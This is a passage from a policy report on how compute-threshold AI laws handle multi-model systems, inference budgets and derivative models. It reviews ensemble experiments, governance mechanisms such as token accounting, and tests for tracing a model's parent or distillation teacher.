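| Five small models together | 38.1% | 1,000 | $1.42 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, the best of the five alone | 27.6% | 200 | $0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.4% | 200 | $0.58 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 41.4% | 200 | $1.90 |

The group beat Llama 3.3 70B in 19 of 21 competitions. It typically reached Llama's final score for $0.10, while Llama's full run cost $0.49. It beat the large Qwen model in only 5 of 21. Its advantage over Qwen 3.5 9B was not statistically significant, so the group may have done little more than match its best member. Matching that member is still useful to someone who doesn't know in advance which small model will be best.

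A second task offers better evidence that a combination of models can do what its members can't. The models had to speed up a program for a simulated chip. Working alone, none of the five small models reduced the running time by even 0.01 percent. Together they reduced it by 11.1 percent when the feedback showed only that a program was wrong, and by 8.3 percent when it also identified the failed check. The large Qwen model reduced the running time by 30.5 percent with the minimal feedback but not at all with the fuller feedback. These results are only suggestive because they are erratic and come from a single task.

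This does not come close to showing that weak models can replace a frontier model. The large Qwen model was itself almost certainly below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It uses about 10 billion parameters for each token, so it would have needed around 167 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. The five small models won medals in 4 of the 22 competitions, while the best agents built on frontier models win medals in up to 80 percent of them, though they run for 12 to 24 hours per attempt.

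Combining models works less well when nothing can score their answers. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models answered medical questions, and their majority vote was correct 88.0 percent of the time, while the best single model scored 88.3 percent. Weaker models can outvote a strong one. Even the best possible committee, identifiable only in hindsight, reached 89.4 percent. Running all twelve models cost $60.60, while running one of them, Mistral Large 3, cost $2.96. Repeated attempts by one small model may be a better use of the money, since *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) cites evidence that they can beat a larger model at the same compute.

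Combining weak models therefore helps most when a computer can check their work. In this respect cyberattacks are more worrying than many other risks, because an attacker can often tell whether an attempt has worked.

No published test appears to compare a system of models somewhat below a threshold, such as ten models of 2 × 10^24 FLOP each, with one model above it, although this comparison would matter most for the law.

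### Ten thousand agents on a frontier model

In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a smooth solution to the equations describing fluid flow can break down at a point called a singularity. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the proof was found by about 10,000 agents running on an advanced model that was not publicly available.

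The proof shows what many agents can achieve with a frontier model, but it is no evidence that 10,000 agents running a weak model would have succeeded. OpenAI said it launched the effort partly because of a "step change in performance" in its internal model. It also isn't known how far a single agent would have got with the same compute.

According to OpenAI figures quoted in a blog post by Willison (2026), the agents took 88 hours, sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Those tokens would cost about $6.5 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, which Willison uses to estimate the cost of the company's whole effort on several problems.

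OpenAI has not published the size of the internal model. Even if it used a trillion parameters for each token, writing 130 billion tokens would have taken only:

2 × 10^12 × (1.3 × 10^11) = 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP

That is less than 3 percent of the EU's 10^25 threshold. The agents also read text, but even if reading and writing together took ten times as much compute, the total would still be below 10^25. So a law that applied today's training thresholds to inference would probably have missed one of the most impressive uses of inference so far.

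The gap in the laws' coverage of systems matters less here, because the agents' abilities came largely from a model whose developer probably already has legal duties, even for internal use.

### Whether strong models and high costs limit the problem

Defenders of training-compute thresholds can reply that scaffolds mostly help models that are already strong, and some evidence supports this. The large Qwen model gained the most from Nananukul and Kejriwal's scaffold, and Kim and colleagues found that more capable models did better under every team structure.

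But Kim and colleagues also found that teams of agents tended to stop improving results once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time, so adding agents can help most when a model is still fairly weak. A scaffold mainly needs a model that succeeds occasionally, and models below the compute thresholds now succeed at difficult tasks, as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro does in software engineering. The reply is therefore less convincing than it was when models of that size could do much less.

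Defenders can also point out that large inference budgets are expensive and cloud companies would notice them. OpenAI's agents wrote about 25 million tokens a minute, while the highest standard limit Ansari records for Anthropic's customers is 10 million input tokens a minute. Input and output limits aren't directly comparable, but a customer who wanted to repeat OpenAI's effort would probably have to arrange it with the provider.

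Smaller efforts are much harder to detect. The entire run with the five small models cost $1.42 per competition, and models of that size fit on one consumer graphics card, so someone can run them at home without a cloud company. Cost and visibility therefore limit frontier-scale projects far more than they limit long-running work with small models.

### Proposals to measure and limit inference

Ansari's twenty mechanisms for governing inference differ in what they would measure and who could operate them. These are some of the main ones:

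| Proposal | What it measures or controls | Who could operate it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token accounting | Tokens a model reads, writes and uses for reasoning | The company serving the model | In commercial use |
| Customer identification | Which account sent a request | The company serving the model | In commercial use |
| Rate limits | Requests or tokens per customer | The company serving the model | In commercial use |
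| Tool permissions and sandboxes | Which actions an agent can take, and where | The agent platform or the agent's builder | In commercial use |
| Hardware attestation | Which model produced an answer, and in what environment | A cloud company, with an outside verifier | Two to three years |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Which model produced an answer, without revealing its weights | The company serving the model, with an outside verifier | Five to ten years |
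| Energy monitoring | Electricity used for each request | A data-center operator | Speculative |

A limit on the number of tokens a customer uses is the closest equivalent to a training-compute threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already count tokens for billing, so a law could require them to report customers who exceed the limit. The companies could convert tokens into FLOP because they know how many parameters their own models use.

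Choosing which amount of inference to measure is difficult. A chatbot that writes 1,300 tokens a day for each of 100 million users produces as many tokens every day as OpenAI's agents needed for their proof, so a threshold on each company's total would mostly identify popular products. A useful rule would have to measure how much inference someone devotes to one problem, and a customer could hide this by using several accounts or providers.

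Any fixed limit would also become outdated. Ansari warns that as algorithms improve, dangerous capabilities will require less inference compute, just as they require less training compute. The amount of compute is already a poor guide to what a system can do. Kim and colleagues built a formula based on a system's model, tools, number of agents and coordination overhead, and it explained only about 37 to 41 percent of the variation in performance.

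Identifying customers would help investigators after an incident, but it is harder for inference than for training. A company that rents computers for a large training run is easy to identify, whereas inference providers receive enormous numbers of small, automated requests. Monitoring requests also raises privacy problems, and Ansari compares it to communications surveillance. Google's cloud service already does some of this monitoring by keeping prompts and answers for 60 days for certain advanced models, including Claude Mythos, whatever the developer's retention policy.

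Tool permissions and sandboxes seem more promising for agents because they don't depend on a compute estimate. An agent that repairs computer networks could have permission to change only its customer's systems. This would reduce the risk whether the agent contained one frontier model or ten small ones. But the agent's builder often has to set up the restrictions, and a malicious builder would leave them out.

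Ansari rates thirteen of the twenty mechanisms as adequate against users with few resources, six against moderately capable users and three against users with the resources of a state. These ratings are largely one researcher's judgment. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven mechanisms and gave five of them the same rating as Ansari.

For open models that people run on their own computers, outside any platform's control, Ansari would fall back on hardware controls. Secure hardware could, for example, attest which model is running and so reveal that someone had replaced an approved model with a modified version. But cloud companies don't yet offer this in their ordinary inference services, and a person running a model at home has no reason to volunteer for it.

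## Can anyone establish what a derivative was made from?

Many rules on derivatives depend on knowing which model a derivative came from, and hardware attestation can't show this. Applying the EU's one-third rule requires knowing the original model's training compute, calculating a merged model's total requires knowing the compute of every parent, and applying New York's repealed distillation clause required knowing the teacher's identity. Someone can usually trace a derivative if its maker names the parent or publishes the weights. It is much harder to prove that a company trained a student model on another model's outputs.

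### How many derivatives declare a parent

Hugging Face is the largest public repository of models. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, collected records of 2,942,466 models there. A slightly earlier count, by Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, found 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026, of which 750,495, or 29 percent, had a recorded link to a parent. After removing faulty links, they counted:

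- 270,177 adapters, which add small trainable parts to a model whose own weights stay fixed
- 243,502 fine-tuned models
- 124,908 quantized models, which store the same weights at lower precision
- 14,455 merged models

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) put the share of models with a declared parent at under 30 percent, and it has hardly changed since. Some developers of the remaining models trained them from scratch, but many published no documentation, so nobody knows how many derivatives there are.

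Hugging Face doesn't require developers to name a parent or check the parents they name. Information also disappears as people modify each other's models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced some model families through nearly 40 generations. On average, a derivative's model card, the page that describes it, was about half as long as its parent's. The license changed in 15 percent of derivations, often to a more permissive one, even though some original licenses, such as Google's for Gemma, require developers to pass on the same terms. Contracts requiring each modifier to pass on compute figures might be no more effective.

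### Comparing weights

If both models' weights are available, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, can test whether the two began from the same random starting weights. Their test relies on the numbering of a network's hidden units, the small components within each layer. The numbering is arbitrary, because shuffling the units and their connections leaves the model's answers unchanged. But fine-tuning normally preserves it. The test has three steps:

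1. Compare every hidden unit in a layer of one model with every unit in the same layer of the other.
2. Find the pairing of units that gives the greatest overall similarity.
3. Check whether units tend to pair with the unit that has the same number.

If two models were trained independently, the pairing is random, so the researchers can calculate exactly how unlikely a given match would be. They correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models. One of these models was Llemma, whose training added 750 billion tokens to Llama 2's, equal to 37.5 percent of the original training budget. A modification can therefore exceed the EU's one-third threshold and still leave clear evidence of which model it was made from.

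Someone can defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that realigns the units first. It works even if the two models have different structures or someone has retrained whole layers, but unlike the first test, it doesn't give exact probabilities.

Weight comparison can also work from a small part of a model. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model's 15 gigabytes and compares the sample with 37 well-known base models. It identified the right parent for 13 of 13 models and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The benchmark is small, however. Even if the comparisons were independent, a tool with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 3 percent would raise no false alarms in 107 comparisons about one time in twenty.

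The same tool can estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. Most merging methods take roughly a weighted average of the parents' weights, so a sample of the merged weights is close to the same average of the parents' samples. For Monarch-7B, whose maker published shares of 36, 34 and 30 percent, the tool recovered 37.1, 34.7 and 29.1 percent. But it needs a list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir gave it a model's grandparents without the true parent, it assigned one grandparent a 44 percent share, which reflected distant ancestry rather than a merge recipe. It also found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer had expanded the parent from 32 layers to 48.

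A dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro model shows how hard such evidence is to use. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between a pattern in Pangu's weights and the corresponding pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that Pangu was derived from Qwen, the group's analysis disappeared from the web, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir no neutral party was able to repeat it.

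### Comparing outputs through an API

Outsiders can't read the weights of a model that its developer offers only through an API. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare answers instead:

1. Choose random short prompts with no obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost every model continues with "be".
2. Send them to the suspected derivative, the possible parent and several unrelated control models.
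3. Count how often each model's next token matches the suspect's.
4. Conclude that the suspect is a derivative only if the possible parent matches it significantly more often than every control model does.

On benchmarks covering more than 600 models, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the derivatives, and 90 to 95 percent of the models it identified as derivatives were correctly identified. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to the much larger models that compute thresholds are meant to cover. Heavy fine-tuning can erase the similarity, and a developer who knows about the test can alter the model's answers to avoid detection. Models trained on similar data may also give similar answers by coincidence.

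Error rates matter more when a regulator does not already suspect a particular parent. If a test wrongly matched 1 percent of unrelated pairs, comparing one model with 1,000 possible parents would produce about ten false matches.

Researchers also usually need models whose developers have declared what they were made from, so that they can check their tests against those declarations. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) treats a developer's statement on Hugging Face as the most reliable answer available. The published accuracy of such tests is therefore mostly measured on models whose developers weren't hiding their origin.

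Other methods require less access to the suspect model but more information from the original developer. *Stemma* (2026) uses only the suspect model's text output, but it needs the original model's token probabilities and assumes that nobody has tried to evade the test. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact tests, but they are costly and require information about the original training data, such as the order of the documents. Developers may not want to disclose that information to an outside auditor.

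### Looking for a teacher in a student

Weight tests can't detect distillation into a model trained from scratch, because the student shares no weights with its teacher. Zhu and colleagues count such a student as independent. An investigator has to look for traces of the teacher in the student's behavior instead. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found that shared word sequences alone were unreliable for identifying the teacher, but that students did tend to copy their teachers' grammatical patterns.

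Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspected student with an earlier version of itself. They collect answers from several possible teachers and measure each version's loss on them, which is lower when the model finds an answer more predictable. Each teacher's score is:

score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the suspected student

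The method picks the teacher with the highest average score, which is the one whose answers became most predictable between the two versions. When the real teacher was among the candidates, the method identified it for all 19 students the researchers trained and for seven publicly released models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1.

Deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher is harder. Half the test cases left the real teacher out, so guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. The method was right 82.9 percent of the time for new students of teachers it had been calibrated on, but only 60.5 percent for students of other teachers. In that second group, it named a wrong teacher for 5 of 19 students when the real one was missing.

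The method also failed completely on students of DeepSeek-R1 when the researchers could see only R1's final answers and not its reasoning. Many closed models hide or summarize their reasoning, so the test is weakest for the kind of teacher that American companies most want to protect. Rawat and colleagues didn't test students with several teachers, and they don't know which model the test would identify as the teacher if a second model had rewritten the first one's answers before training.

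Their results for well-known models are suggestive at best, and they call them preliminary. They found signs that DeepSeek-R1 had learned from OpenAI's o1 or from an Alibaba model, QwQ-32B-Preview. But OpenAI's open model, GPT-OSS, most resembled R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, and the researchers had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS to compare it with. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the project.

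### The accusations of 2026

American companies have based their accusations of distillation mainly on records of who used their models. *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude* (Rowe, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation the same month. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026).

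A September advisory from the National Security Agency and other US agencies similarly accused six Chinese companies of model distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. Later that month, OpenAI alleged wide-scale distillation by Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

The replies have come mostly from people outside the accused companies. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported on the June accusation (Chen and Zhang 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The article quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said Anthropic wanted to hold back China's progress. China's commerce ministry called the September claims groundless and described distillation as a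 neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). After American claims in July about Moonshot's Kimi K3, researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, and some credited the model's technical innovations (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

Account records can be good evidence that someone collected answers on a large scale, but they are much weaker evidence of what that person trained on them or how much a particular model improved. Only the teacher's provider holds the full records, so outsiders have to trust its interpretation of them.

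Even full proof would barely change an EU compute total. Suppose each of the 29 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, from a teacher that uses 200 billion parameters for each token. Generating them would take:

2 × (200 × 10^9) × (29 × 10^9) ≈ 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 0.1 percent of the systemic-risk threshold. Nor would proof make the student a frontier model in California or New York.

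### How a 30 percent error can decide a case

Applying the one-third rule requires two compute figures as well as the parent model's identity. The European Commission allows an error margin of 30 percent of the reported figure and expects the provider to document its method, assumptions and uncertainties.

Suppose a model took exactly 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train and another company uses 3 × 10^23 FLOP to modify it. The true share is 37.5 percent of the original training compute, so the company should become a provider. But if it estimates its own compute at 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, the reported share is 30 percent and it has no new duties. Its true compute is 25 percent above the estimate, which is within the permitted margin.

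If the original model's compute is also uncertain by 30 percent, the true share can be anywhere from 0.54 to 1.86 times the reported one (0.7 ÷ 1.3 and 1.3 ÷ 0.7). For any reported share between about 18 and 62 percent, the true share could then be on the other side of one third. The range is narrower if the company uses the 6 × P × D formula for both figures, because an error in the number of parameters cancels out.

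Outsiders use the same two methods as developers but have to fill in missing numbers. For one model in the Commission's annex, the developer had published a figure of 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The Commission assumed that the chips ran at 50 percent of their peak speed and estimated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If they ran at 35 percent, the true figure would be about 4.6 × 10^23, so that one wrong assumption would take up the whole margin of error.

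Estimates for closed models can be much worse. If an outsider knows only that a model uses 100 to 300 billion parameters per token and learned from 10 to 30 trillion tokens, its training compute could be anywhere from 6 × 10^24 to 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That ninefold range includes the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission can demand the developer's records, but a company that builds on the model can't.

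### Which rules need evidence of origins

| Rule | What someone has to establish about a model's origins |
|---|---|
| EU one-third rule | The original model's training compute, or that the modifier can't know or estimate it |
| EU compute total for a merged model | Every parent, its compute and any base model the parents share |
| SB 1047's rules on derivatives | That the weights came from a covered model |
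| New York's repealed distillation clause | The teacher, and that it was a frontier model |
| Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act | The source model and, for a distilled student, whether it learned from the outputs before or after the order |
| Own-compute test in California and New York | How much of the training the company did itself |
| Revenue tests, capability tests and rules on use | Nothing |

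Current tests best support rules like SB 1047's, which depended on copied weights, but a regulator would need the power to inspect a closed product's weights. The tests least support rules on distillation. The FRONTIER Act's cut-off date would be especially hard to apply, because comparing successive versions of a student model can at most show that it learned from a teacher sometime between two releases.

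Developers could make all of these rules easier to apply by recording a model's origins during training. Erfan and colleagues describe tools that produce signed records of the data and computing environment, some backed by secure hardware. Such records would help honest people prove how they modified a model, but someone who wanted to hide the parent model could choose not to create one.

A regulator can apply a revenue test by reading a company's accounts, without knowing anything about its models. A capability test requires access to the derivative but not to its parent, and a rule on hiring software depends on what the product is for. All three can still apply when a developer lies about where its model came from.
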